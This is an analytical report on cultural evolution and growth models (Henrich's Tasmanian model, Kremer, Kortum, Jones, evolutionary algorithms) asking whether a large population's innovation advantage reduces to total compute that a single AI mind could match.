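# Whether the innovation advantage of large populations reduces to more total compute for one mind

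## What does population size have to do with invention?

Anthropologists and archaeologists have argued since the 1960s over whether the size of a society affects its technology. The current form of the idea is that large populations whose members are in contact invent more and forget less than small, isolated ones. This leaves open whether the extra people matter as separate minds, each with its own memory and mistakes, or only because they do more thinking in total. If only the total matters, a single AI system that did as much thinking might invent as much as a whole society.

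People usually invent by altering a practice they learned from others. They pass on the altered version, and over generations the practice becomes more elaborate or more effective. Researchers call this cumulative culture. *Eureka!*, a survey of work on innovation, compares it to a ratchet, which turns one way and does not slip back. Eventually the stock of techniques far exceeds what any one person could work out in a lifetime, and most users have little idea why the techniques work.

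### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that inventions come more from networks of people who learn selectively from one another than from gifted individuals. They call such a network a collective brain, and argue that inventions no more depend on heroic geniuses than thoughts depend on one particular neuron.

"Innovation in the Collective Brain" traces new ideas to luck, recombination and incremental improvement. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by luck, after a mould drifted in through an open window and killed his bacteria. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber after he accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove. Neither accident would have helped someone who did not know what to look for, and Goodyear had already learned from a rubber company what was wrong with its product. Recombination joins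 ideas that had been separate. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus this way, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. The incandescent light bulb is an example of incremental improvement, since at least 22 people had invented one before Edison and Swan modified the design and made it sell.

Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these are case studies and that nobody has counted the sources across a random sample of inventions. The double discoveries suggest that no single discoverer was indispensable, as the collective brain account requires. But they also suggest that two people who have read the same books may have the same idea, so the second person adds less than a head count implies.

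On this account, how fast a collective brain innovates depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and transmission variance. Sociality is the number of people a learner can learn from, which rises with population and contact. Transmission fidelity is the accuracy with which skills pass from person to person; teaching, writing and a long childhood all raise it. Transmission variance is how much the copies differ from one another. Most deviations do harm, since there are more ways to break a tool than to improve it, but a rare lucky one can spread if learners pick out the best copies. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022), a later restatement, refers more broadly to the diversity of ideas and practices, and attributes large leaps mostly to luck and recombination.

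Only sociality resembles a count of people, and more of it is not always better. If everyone can see everyone else, they may all copy the same few successful people, leaving too little variety to recombine. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore expect an optimal degree of connection, though they think real societies are still well below it.

### The Tasmanian case

The standard example of a small population losing technology is Tasmania. People probably walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas replaced the land bridge with some 200 kilometres of water. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that when Europeans arrived ten thousand years later, they found a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing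 spears and sewn bark canoes.

The Tasmanians also seem to have had less technology than their ancestors. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had vanished from the record. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites around the same time, although one researcher has argued that the earlier fish bones came from the guts of butchered seals and that the Tasmanians may never have fished.

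In Henrich's explanation, a small population can lose a craft without anyone becoming less intelligent. Suppose everyone who learns to make nets copies the best net-maker around. Because copying is hard, most learners end up worse than their model, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. With thousands of learners, somebody will probably match or beat the model, so the next generation has at least as good a net-maker to copy. With a few dozen, probably nobody will, and the next generation starts from a slightly worse net. Over centuries, these small declines add up to the loss of the craft. Easy skills survive because learners can copy them without losing much. In Henrich's mathematical version of the argument, population size means the number of people who learn from one another, not the number of inhabitants.

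In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) call such losses the Tasmanian effect. They add that small societies also have a simpler disadvantage, because a society with few people will have few inventors if useful inventions are rare.

### How well the premise stands

Islands offer a cleaner test than mainland peoples do, because water limits who can learn from whom. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing technology of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Populations ranged from about 1,100 on Malekula to about 275,000 on Hawaii, and the smaller ones had less complicated gear. Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Well-connected Yap had 43 kinds of tool, while remote Santa Cruz, with almost as many people, had 24.

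Ten societies is a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding peoples. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even after the study accounted for the risk of food sources failing.

Collard also co-wrote the most thorough critique of the idea, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016). The paper argues that Henrich's result depends on learners finding and copying the single best performer. In simulations where children copy only a same-sex parent, or where people copy whatever is most common, population size makes no difference to skill. The paper adds that fieldwork in small societies mostly points to learning from parents.

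They also dispute the Tasmanian record. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact archaeologists can show the Tasmanians gave up, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. This would contradict Henrich's explanation, in which difficult skills are lost first.

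Vaesen and colleagues counted eight statistical tests that compared population with at least one rival cause, and only two of them, the Oceania study and the study of farmers and herders, showed an effect of population. Neither controlled for specialisation. A large society can support a full-time blacksmith, who improves through practice even though fewer people now learn smithing from one another. This may be the most interesting objection for the comparison with AI, because hours of practice seem more like an amount of thinking than a number of thinkers.

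In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) point to field studies in which children first learn from their parents and later update from more skilled people, as Aka foragers in central Africa do with great elephant hunters. They also note that Henrich had already included parental learning in his model. It slows change but doesn't alter the population size that separates gain from loss, as long as people sometimes copy the best performer.

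Their main complaint is that the head counts cover single local groups, while the theory is about all the people who share information. The failed tests treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held communal rituals every year. They did the same with the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California, who shared a shell currency. The counts are also unreliable. The North Foothills Yokuts number 360 in the source behind nearly all the negative results, but 3,900 in another. Several of the six negative studies also used the same or very similar data, so their results are not independent.

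The reply is convincing about learning and about the head counts. It is weaker on Tasmania, which Henrich and colleagues set aside for a separate paper, remarking that little depends on a single example. If, as the argument from contact implies, hardly anybody has measured the number that matters, a failed test counts for little against the theory, but the theory has also faced fewer real tests than its supporters might like.

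Later work has clarified this problem more than solved it. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulated a group of 200 people who exchanged a migrant with a neighbouring group at most about once in fifty time steps. Alone, the group kept about 40 tools. With a neighbour of 400 people, it kept about 135, of which some 55 existed only in the smaller group. By the model's formula, an isolated group would need roughly 370 people to keep 135 tools. Two peoples of equal size could therefore have very different toolkits because of rare contact that a census would not show and archaeologists would find very hard to detect.

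Among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does, according to several surveys cited in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). The reason, according to *Tool use as adaptation*, is that specialised and elaborate tools protect people against the failure of a food source. Among food producers, population size is the better predictor. Laboratory results are also mixed. In a paper-plane experiment with 543 people, larger groups failed to improve over the generations (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019).

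The data on modern cities are far better. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research that found more patents per person in larger cities. In *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024) calculate that doubling the size of an American metropolitan area is associated with about 4% higher average wages, a rough sign of productivity. But city size may not be the cause, since productive people may move to large cities, and under some conditions chance alone can produce the pattern.

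On this evidence, the number of people who learn from one another probably affects how much technology a society can build up and keep, at least for skills that are hard to copy. Risk, specialisation and much else also affect it. Tasmania illustrates the mechanism well but is doubtful evidence for it. Census population is a poor guide to how many people learn from one another.

### One mind or many

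The collective brain analogy likens a society to a brain and its people to neurons, which suggests that one large enough brain might do what a society does. The analogy is weakest in how the parts communicate. Neurons in one head exchange signals all the time, while people have to talk, demonstrate or write things down, and a lot gets lost along the way. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference helps or hurts invention.

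Compute here means the total number of computing operations that go into a task. One mind is a system whose parts share memory and goals and can easily read one another's results, such as a thousand processors pursuing one goal from one shared memory. A population is a set of learners with separate memories who influence one another only through limited communication. The distinction depends on how information moves, not on the number of bodies or machines. A thousand copies of the same AI model are therefore a population if each keeps its own notes and they exchange short messages, even though they began identical. Many real systems will fall between the two.

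The weak claim is that one mind with the same compute, variation and memory as a population would innovate as much if they were arranged in the right way. For example, twenty cooks in twenty villages might each work on a soup and swap recipes at a yearly fair. A single cook with twenty times the hours and a perfect memory could keep twenty notebooks, develop each recipe without looking at the others, and compare them once a year. If this cook's soup turns out as good as the villages', the weak claim holds in this case.

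The strong claim is that the rate of innovation depends only on total compute, however that compute is arranged. Apple picking works roughly this way, since a hundred hours of picking fill about the same number of crates whether one person works all of them or ten people work ten each. If invention is like apple picking, the cook can throw away the notebooks and spend every hour on a single recipe without losing anything.

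The strong claim implies the weak one, but not the reverse. The cook with twenty notebooks succeeds by imitating the separation between the villages. That would show that one mind can work the way a population does, but not that this way of working makes no difference. People arguing about AI can easily mistake the first conclusion for the second.

Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, applies the idea of the collective brain to AI. He calls large language models the most powerful tools yet for reaching the knowledge that the collective brain has stored. He answers the complaint that such models can only recombine existing ideas by arguing that humans do the same and that new ideas come from recombination. If he is right, the models have access to the raw material of invention, but how much they invent may still depend on how their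 developers arrange them.

If the strong claim is true, a forecaster who wants to know how much AI will invent can add up the operations and ignore whether they run as one large system or a million small ones. If only the weak claim is true, the forecaster also needs to know how the compute is organized. A developer with enormous compute could get little invention from it by using it all on one line of thought, but could fix this by redesigning the system. If both claims are false, separate minds contribute something that no design of a single mind can replace, and a world that relied on a single AI would invent less than we would expect from its compute.

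Historical evidence alone cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. Each additional person adds another brain's worth of computation, but also another memory, set of experiences and pair of hands. All of these rise together in both Oceania and American cities, so even a perfect correlation between population and technology would be compatible with the strong claim, with the weak claim alone, and with neither. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of the number of minds, someone has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Theorists can do this in a model, and experimenters can at least attempt it in a laboratory.

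## Does Henrich's model need many learners or many attempts?

Henrich's account of how a small society can lose a craft rests on a short algebraic model in which N stands for population. The model makes it easy to vary the number of minds while holding the amount of work fixed. It supports the view that separate minds matter if N has to count people, but if N could equally count one person's attempts, the model is about the total number of attempts.

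### The equation

Henrich considers N learners and one skill, such as making nets, and scores each learner's ability with a number, z. At each step, all the learners copy the most skilled person in the group. α (alpha) is how far the typical copy falls short of that person's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β (beta) is how much the copies vary, so it is small when everyone makes the same mistakes.

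Each learner copies another person's skill imperfectly. The learner's new skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The curve peaks α below the skill of the person being copied, and β sets its width. The few learners who surpass that person have draws from far out in the tail.

To find out what happens to the group's average skill, Henrich starts from the Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology. It splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to faulty transmission. Here selection raises the average, because the learners copy someone better than average, and faulty copying lowers it. Henrich works out both parts from standard facts about the Gumbel distribution:

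1. If the group's skills follow a curve that peaks at a, the average skill is a + 0.577β. The average lies above the peak because of the long tail, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant (Euler's), rounded.
2. The best of N people has an expected skill of a + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. The best person is therefore β ln N above the average, and the group gains this much by choosing that person as its model.
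4. The average copy falls α − 0.577β short of the model, and the group loses this much by copying badly.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the result:

change in average skill per step = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of learners because very lucky results are rare. Far into the upper tail, a result that is better by β is about 2.7 times rarer, so a group has to be about 2.7 times as large to expect one. Having ten times as many learners therefore adds only 2.3β to the gain.

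Skill improves if the change is above zero, which requires

N > exp(α/β − 0.577)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Henrich's examples are a simpler skill with α/β = 7 and a complex one with α/β = 9. The thresholds are about 616 learners for the simpler skill and about 4,550 for the complex one. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a simulation, arrives at about 639 and 4,806, which is close for an estimate from random runs.

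For the simpler skill, a group of 100 gains 4.61β at each step by copying its most skilled member and loses 6.42β through copying errors, so its average skill falls by 1.82β. In a group of 800, Henrich's rough estimate of how many Tasmanians could have been learning a given craft, the average rises by 0.26β per step.

### One learner, many attempts

Imagine a single net-maker with nobody to learn from. Each season she makes 100 nets, each time trying to copy the best net from the season before. The typical copy is worse than the original by α, and the quality of the copies varies with a spread of β. At the end of the season she keeps the best new net to copy next season and burns the others, along with the net she had been copying.

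Henrich's equation applies to her nets, and the only change is that the average is over her attempts instead of over people. The four steps of the derivation use the average of N draws, the largest of N draws and the expected loss in copying, and none of these depends on who made the draws. She loses 1.82β a season, the same as a village of 100, and would lose nothing if she could make 616 nets.

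Henrich himself comes close to treating the N learners as repeated attempts. He says the N individuals could be the same bone-tool makers from one season to the next or successive generations, though he thinks generations are more relevant to Tasmania. *Demography* likewise notes that the model works the same whether information passes between generations or between individuals. In Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a programming tutorial on the same equation, the "population" is a list of N numbers. At each step the program finds the largest number, draws N new numbers around it, and replaces the old list with them. A reader who didn't know the Tasmania story could take the list for one person's output.

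If every attempt takes the same amount of compute, then N is proportional to compute per step. In this model, one mind that makes N equally varied attempts does as well as N people, so the weak claim is almost trivially true. But that much variety may be hard to achieve, since one person's attempts are likely to resemble one another.

### Keeping the earlier best

Oddly, the net-maker burns last season's best net and continues from one of her new ones, even though in most seasons all of the new ones are worse. The villagers do the same. Once the new generation has copied the master, the master's own skill drops out of the model, even if nobody has matched it.

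This assumption is reasonable over generations, because masters die, but odd over seasons. It would mean that the best tool-maker in the group loses her skill every winter and has to relearn it by imitating what she used to do. The threshold depends entirely on this assumption. If the earlier best remains available, both as a skill someone can still perform and as a model to copy, the group or the single learner continues from the old best or the best new attempt, whichever is better, so a round of bad attempts no longer lowers the level of skill.

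The expected gain follows from Henrich's own assumptions. The probability that the best of N attempts beats the old best by more than some amount x is 1 − exp(−N·e^(−α/β)·e^(−x/β)). Adding this up over all positive values of x gives

expected gain per step = β · Ein(N·e^(−α/β))

where Ein(x), a form of what mathematicians call the exponential integral, is the integral of (1 − e^(−u))/u from 0 to x. The quantity in the brackets is roughly the number of attempts per step that we should expect to beat the model. For α/β = 7, about one attempt in 1,100 succeeds. Ein is positive whenever its argument is, so the expected gain is always above zero and the threshold disappears. Even one attempt per step leads to improvement in the end.

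So far all N attempts start from the same model. A single learner could instead make them in sequence, and switch to a new model as soon as an attempt succeeds. The expected gain from N attempts is then

N · β · Ein(e^(−α/β))

which is never less than the gain from N simultaneous attempts. If two attempts succeed in the same step, people working at the same time can use only the better one, while the learner working in sequence has already built the later success on the earlier one.

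The table gives the change per step for α/β = 7, in multiples of β. The gains with retention are this report's calculations, not Henrich's.

| Attempts per step (N) | Earlier best discarded | Earlier best kept, attempts at the same time | Earlier best kept, attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.42 | +0.0009 | +0.0009 |
| 100 | −1.82 | +0.089 | +0.091 |
| 616 | 0.00 | +0.49 | +0.56 |
| 800 | +0.26 | +0.62 | +0.73 |
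| 4,000 | +1.87 | +1.88 | +3.65 |

With 100 attempts, retaining the old master's skill level when nobody beats it turns a steady decline into a slow gain. It hardly matters whether the attempts are simultaneous, because two attempts very rarely succeed in the same step. Retention still helps above Henrich's threshold. Even with 800 learners, nobody beats the old master in about 48% of steps, and without retention the group's skill falls in each of those steps.

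With 4,000 simultaneous attempts, keeping the old best adds almost nothing, because somebody nearly always beats it. A large population in this model therefore replaces what it loses without needing to retain it. Making the attempts in sequence, however, gains almost twice as much as making them simultaneously. Simultaneous successes overlap, so the gain from adding people grows only with the logarithm of their number, while the gain from adding attempts in sequence grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

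This counts against the strong claim. The same 800 attempts, using the same total compute, yield 0.26β, 0.62β or 0.73β, depending on how the learners organize them. Arrangement matters even in a model this simple, but here it favours one continuous line of work, which is the opposite of what the collective brain idea might lead us to expect.

Each step in the sequential column is a fixed budget of attempts, not a fixed length of time. One net-maker working at human speed needs about 800 times as long as 800 net-makers to make 800 nets, so a village may well prefer 0.62β this year to 0.73β in 800 years.

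### Programs that discard their parents

Computer scientists have studied nearly the same choice for decades in evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by randomly changing existing ones and selecting among the results. The simplest kind takes one solution, the parent, and makes λ (lambda) altered copies, the offspring. It then picks the best offspring. A parent-discarding algorithm always continues from that offspring, even if it is worse than the parent. A parent-keeping algorithm switches to the offspring only if it is at least as good as the parent.

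The standard test problem, OneMax, is deliberately easy. A solution is a row of n switches, and its score is the number of switches that are on. The program receives only the score. It makes an offspring by flipping each switch with probability 1/n, which changes one switch on average.

Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, found a sharp threshold in the number of offspring a parent-discarding program needs. For n switches, a program solves OneMax efficiently if it has at least as many offspring as the logarithm of n to the base e/(e − 1), or about 2.18 ln n. That is about 15 offspring for a thousand switches and about 30 for a million. If the number falls short by any fixed percentage, the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially with n.

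*Self-adjusting Population Sizes for Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt, 2023) attributes the threshold to the balance between progress and "fallbacks", steps in which every offspring is worse than the parent. About 37% of offspring are exact copies of the parent because none of their switches flipped, and a fallback can happen only if there are no exact copies. If all but one of a thousand switches are on, 7 offspring give about a 4% chance that none is an exact copy and about a 0.3% chance that one of them fixes the last switch. The program therefore slips back much more often than it advances. With 15 offspring, those chances are about 0.1% and 0.6%, and the program usually gets every switch on.

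Extra offspring therefore serve as a memory in these programs, because at least one of them will probably be an exact copy of the parent by chance. Jägersküpper and Storch (2006) had shown earlier, in *When the plus strategy performs better than the comma strategy*, that with many offspring, programs that discard the parent behave almost identically to programs that keep it. They also showed that with few offspring, programs that discard the parent are inefficient on every problem that has a single best solution. Henrich's learners never make exact copies, so his populations can keep a skill only if at least one learner surpasses it. This is why his model needs hundreds or thousands of learners, while the programs need 15 or 30 offspring.

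Programs that keep the parent have no such threshold, and extra offspring save them no work on OneMax. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) reports a proof that multiplying the number of offspring per step never reduces the expected number of solutions the program has to score. One offspring at a time is therefore optimal, as in the sequential column of the table. According to *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023), the total work stays of the same order up to a certain number of offspring and rises significantly beyond it. Henrich's model with retention behaves similarly. Simultaneous attempts waste little work until a step contains about one expected success, which takes about 1,100 attempts when α/β = 7, and at that point they waste a fifth of the work.

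The resemblance is limited because skill in Henrich's model can rise indefinitely, while OneMax has a best solution and gets harder as the program approaches it. But the two fields independently developed models in which a minimum population is necessary only because the group discards its best result.

### Vaesen's objections

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen tested Henrich's algebra by changing two of its assumptions: the Gumbel distribution and the rule that everyone copies the most skilled person. Vaesen later wrote the critique of the population hypothesis with Collard and others.

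Henrich justifies the Gumbel distribution by noting that the highest values in repeated samples from many kinds of distribution approximately follow one. Vaesen replies that the original distribution still matters, because different ones produce different Gumbel distributions. He adds that researchers typically use the Gumbel for extreme events such as floods and hurricanes, and that adult craftsmen may not differ so much from one another. Henrich had also tried a logistic distribution and found no qualitative difference, but this was a weak test because the upper tail of a logistic distribution thins out at the same rate as a Gumbel's.

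Vaesen substituted the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a much thinner tail. The population effect remained but was weaker. Small groups still lost skills when they shrank, but above about 500 people a change in population size made little difference. He concluded that Henrich's model largely withstands the test.

The general pattern holds under a different distribution, but the thresholds change. This report calculates that with a normal curve that has the same average loss and spread as the Gumbel curve for α/β = 7, a group that discards its best would need about two million learners to maintain the skill, instead of 616. Retention removes the threshold here too, as it does for any distribution that leaves some chance of beating the model. However, the expected gain per attempt, though always positive, is roughly 14,000 times smaller than with the Gumbel curve, and can be far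 too small to matter in anyone's lifetime.

The figure of 616 depends on the distribution, so it can't be taken as a fact about societies or machines. But attempts can replace learners under any distribution. If a group of N people would need two million draws, one person would need the same number.

Vaesen's other objection, to the copying rule, is more fundamental. Powell, Shennan and Thomas had built a simulation on Henrich's model to explain why modern human behaviour appeared in the Late Pleistocene. In their version, children first learn from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult, most likely one of the best. When Vaesen made that choice random, population size had almost no effect, except in groups of fewer than about 50. When learners preferred the most common level of skill, it had no effect. Even under the original rule, 1,000 people could sustain skills only slightly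 more difficult than 250 could.

He does not hold this assumption against Henrich's explanation of Tasmania. If a group loses its skills even when everyone finds the best teacher, it will lose them even more surely when learners choose badly, so the assumption makes the test stricter. But the same assumption makes gains easier to explain, and the argument that one mind could match a population is about gains. That argument rests on the assumption that the mind can tell which of its own attempts is best. A mind that picked at random, or settled on its most frequent result, would get as little from its extra attempts as Vaesen's simulated learners got from their extra neighbours.

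Henrich's variant with parental learning multiplies the whole change in skill by p, the share of the time that people copy the best performer instead of a parent. If p is zero, skill stays constant at any population size. The variant therefore assumes that children copy their parents without loss, a form of retention that the main model leaves out.

### Variety, judgement and memory

One mind can therefore replace Henrich's population if it makes varied attempts, judges them reliably and has a lasting memory. The model indicates roughly how much each of these matters.

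The model's results depend heavily on how varied the attempts are. Suppose one mind's attempts scatter half as widely as a group's, with the same typical loss. The ratio α/β then rises from 7 to 14, and the threshold without retention rises from 616 to about 675,000. With retention there is still no threshold, but each attempt gains about 2,200 times less. A single mind with fixed habits could therefore get almost nothing from the compute of a large population. The same is true of a population whose members all make the same mistakes, so this is an argument for variety more than for the number of minds.

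Judgement is harder to replace than the model suggests, because Henrich's learners never misjudge anyone. A real net-maker might judge a net by one day's catch. If a mediocre net meets a shoal by luck, she may keep it as her best for years and reject real improvements because they catch less on an ordinary day. Parent-keeping programs have the same problem when their scores are unreliable, as Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) describe in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*. If the parent once scored too high, all its offspring look worse, and the program can get stuck for a long time unless it rescores the parent at every step.

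Antipov and colleagues also show that the case for making one attempt at a time fails when scores are unreliable. On OneMax, a program with one offspring per step copes only if errors are rare, at most about one in every n/ln n steps. If errors are much more frequent, the running time grows faster than any polynomial in n. A program whose number of offspring per step is proportional to ln n can tolerate errors in a constant share of its evaluations, with a running time of the same order as without errors. Making several attempts at once therefore helps when judgement is poor. But one program makes all of these attempts, so the result supports a particular way of arranging compute and leaves open whether separate minds would add anything.

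Memory has a drawback that does not appear in Henrich's model, because the model measures skill on a single scale where every improvement is a good place to start the next attempt. On harder problems, the best solution so far may be a dead end. Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024), in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, modified OneMax by giving a small fraction of the solutions a bonus of random size. A program that keeps parents gets stuck on one of these solutions and escapes mainly by finding another with a larger bonus, which is even harder to leave and usually further from the target. For many common distributions of the bonus, the time it needs grows faster than any polynomial. A program that discards parents and has the right number of offspring soon loses any bonus solution it finds, and it reaches the target in time proportional to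 n ln n.

How often forgetting helps is disputed. Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) proved in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* that when the bonuses are all the same size, the parent-discarding program can still be faster, but by a factor of no more than about n ln n. Doerr (2020), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, found no significant advantage to discarding parents on another standard problem, where the program has to jump across a gap of bad solutions to reach the best one. He also warns that the useful range between too few offspring and too many is typically very small. In any case, a mind with a good memory does not have to start from its best result, so the net-maker can keep her best net while she spends a season experimenting with a worse design.

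Accidentally losing the best result sets progress back most when attempts are made one after another. For α/β = 7 and 100 attempts per step, a group that retains its best result gains 0.089β per step. If it loses that result once, it falls back on the best of its 100 new attempts and drops by 1.82β, or about 20 steps of progress. A single learner working in sequence has only the latest attempt to fall back on, which is on average 6.42β worse than the lost best, so one lapse of memory sets the learner back about 70 steps.

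## What does population size stand for in other models?

In Henrich's equation, the population size could equally be the number of attempts one person makes. In other models, depending on the model, a larger population produces more ideas, keeps old ideas from dying out, or helps a new idea reach everyone. A single mind with enough compute could have as many ideas as a large population, but it stores them differently and has nobody to pass them on to.

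### More people, more ideas

The simplest assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used it to explain a million years of history. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and an idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. This gives

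growth rate of technology = g · p

where p is the number of people and g is how inventive each of them is.

Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises to whatever level technology can support. Better farming feeds more people, who have more ideas, so population should grow faster the larger it already is. For most of history it did, growing by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. The pattern ended only in recent decades, as richer people had fewer children.

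The early figures are rough estimates, so it helps to also test the model on regions that had no contact. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If all four started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster. The predictions below use the value of g that matches the Old World's density.

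| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer judged that the technology of the four regions in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land area. If population had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 24. But larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking. The model predicts only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and its value of g is about six times the value that fits the history of world population. The ranking is therefore better evidence that a larger population helps than that this equation correctly describes how it helps.

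The equation does not require separate minds, so one mind with as many chances to invent as a million people would count as a million people. Because progress is proportional to p, a million people achieve in a thousand years what ten million achieve in a hundred. The strong claim therefore holds as long as everyone shares their inventions. The claim fails if the population splits into two isolated halves, because each half then advances at half the speed. One mind with a shared memory avoids this loss, but it would grow as a human population does only if its inventions also brought it more compute.

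### Draws from a fixed pool

Sam Kortum's 1997 growth model treats research as repeated draws from a pool of possible ideas. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) describes each draw as having a random quality, with people using only the best one so far. Population matters because more researchers make more draws.

Progress gets steadily harder if all the draws come from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so after K draws the next one has about a 1 in K chance of setting a record. In Henrich's model, by contrast, each learner starts from the best example so far, and the chance of beating it stays the same.

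How much more draws improve the best idea depends on how common extreme results are. With a Pareto distribution, which has a very thick upper tail, multiplying the number of draws multiplies the quality of the best idea. In one such distribution, quadrupling the draws typically doubles the quality. With thinner tails, extra draws add much less. Kortum therefore needed both a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of draws to explain steady exponential growth.

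The strong claim holds exactly in this model. A thousand researchers making one draw each have the same chance of finding any given idea as one mind making a thousand draws, whether the draws are serial or parallel. In Henrich's model, it mattered how attempts were arranged because an attempt could build on the last success. Whether the strong claim is true of invention in general may therefore depend on how much inventors build on recent successes rather than sample afresh.

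Jones also uses draws, but each one is a recipe that combines existing ingredients. If a cook can include or leave out each ingredient, ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make more than a million. Most recipes are useless, but there are so many that even a thin-tailed distribution will supply enough good ones for exponential growth.

In this version researchers add ingredients, and each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The eleventh ingredient brings 1,024 new recipes, and the twenty-first brings 1,048,576. In the model, evaluating the extra recipes takes no extra work from researchers. If every recipe took the same amount of compute to evaluate, a mind would have to double its compute for each further ingredient. The number of researchers is therefore a poor proxy for compute in this model, although the number of draws is a good one in Kortum's.

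### Duplicated work

Extra researchers may also repeat one another's work. Jones allows for this in an equation that, with slightly different letters, reads

new ideas per year = θ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy ideas are running out. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is below 1, the number of new ideas less than doubles because some of the researchers' work overlaps.

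If a field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers and λ is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the second thousand add only 41% of what the first thousand produced. Doubling output would take 4,000 researchers. If λ were 0.75, the second thousand would add 68%.

The doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily. Jones assumes φ is below 1, so each further percentage gain in the stock of ideas takes more work than the last. Lasting exponential growth then requires a growing number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, φ is 0 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 1% a year. If one mind replaced the researchers, its compute would have to keep growing too.

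One mind may duplicate less work than a population does. If a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked, 500 researchers will try about 394 different ideas, and 1,000 will try about 632. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the number of ideas tried by 1.61, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. One mind that keeps a list of what it has tried could try 500 different ideas in 500 attempts and all 1,000 in 1,000 attempts. The separate researchers do worse in this example because they don't share such a list.

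The example assumes that the mind can think of all 1,000 ideas. A mind that can think of only 200 will run out after 200 attempts, however much compute it has left. In *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016) simulated human groups in which everyone had the same "imagination space", a fixed number of cultural traits that anyone could invent. The number of traits in use at first rose roughly in proportion to population, then levelled off as the group exhausted the space. Adding people or attempts helps only if they can produce new ideas.

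The limited historical evidence suggests that the benefits of having more people outweigh the duplicated work. Kremer fitted the same kind of equation to world population and modern growth rates and found an exponent of about 6/5 on population, so twice as many people produce about 2.3 times as many new ideas. He mentions two possible reasons: people in larger populations have more intellectual contact and can specialise more.

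This estimate follows almost directly from his assumptions. If population growth really was proportional to population, and each percentage gain in technology took more work than the last, extra people must have more than made up for the extra work. His direct estimates of the exponent relating population growth to population are also imprecise. They range from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the period and the weighting, and he warns against relying on them too heavily. A λ below 1 in a crowded research field would still be compatible with an exponent above 1 for all of humanity, because a tenth laboratory working on the same problem mostly repeats the other nine, while an extra village may bring different crops and crafts.

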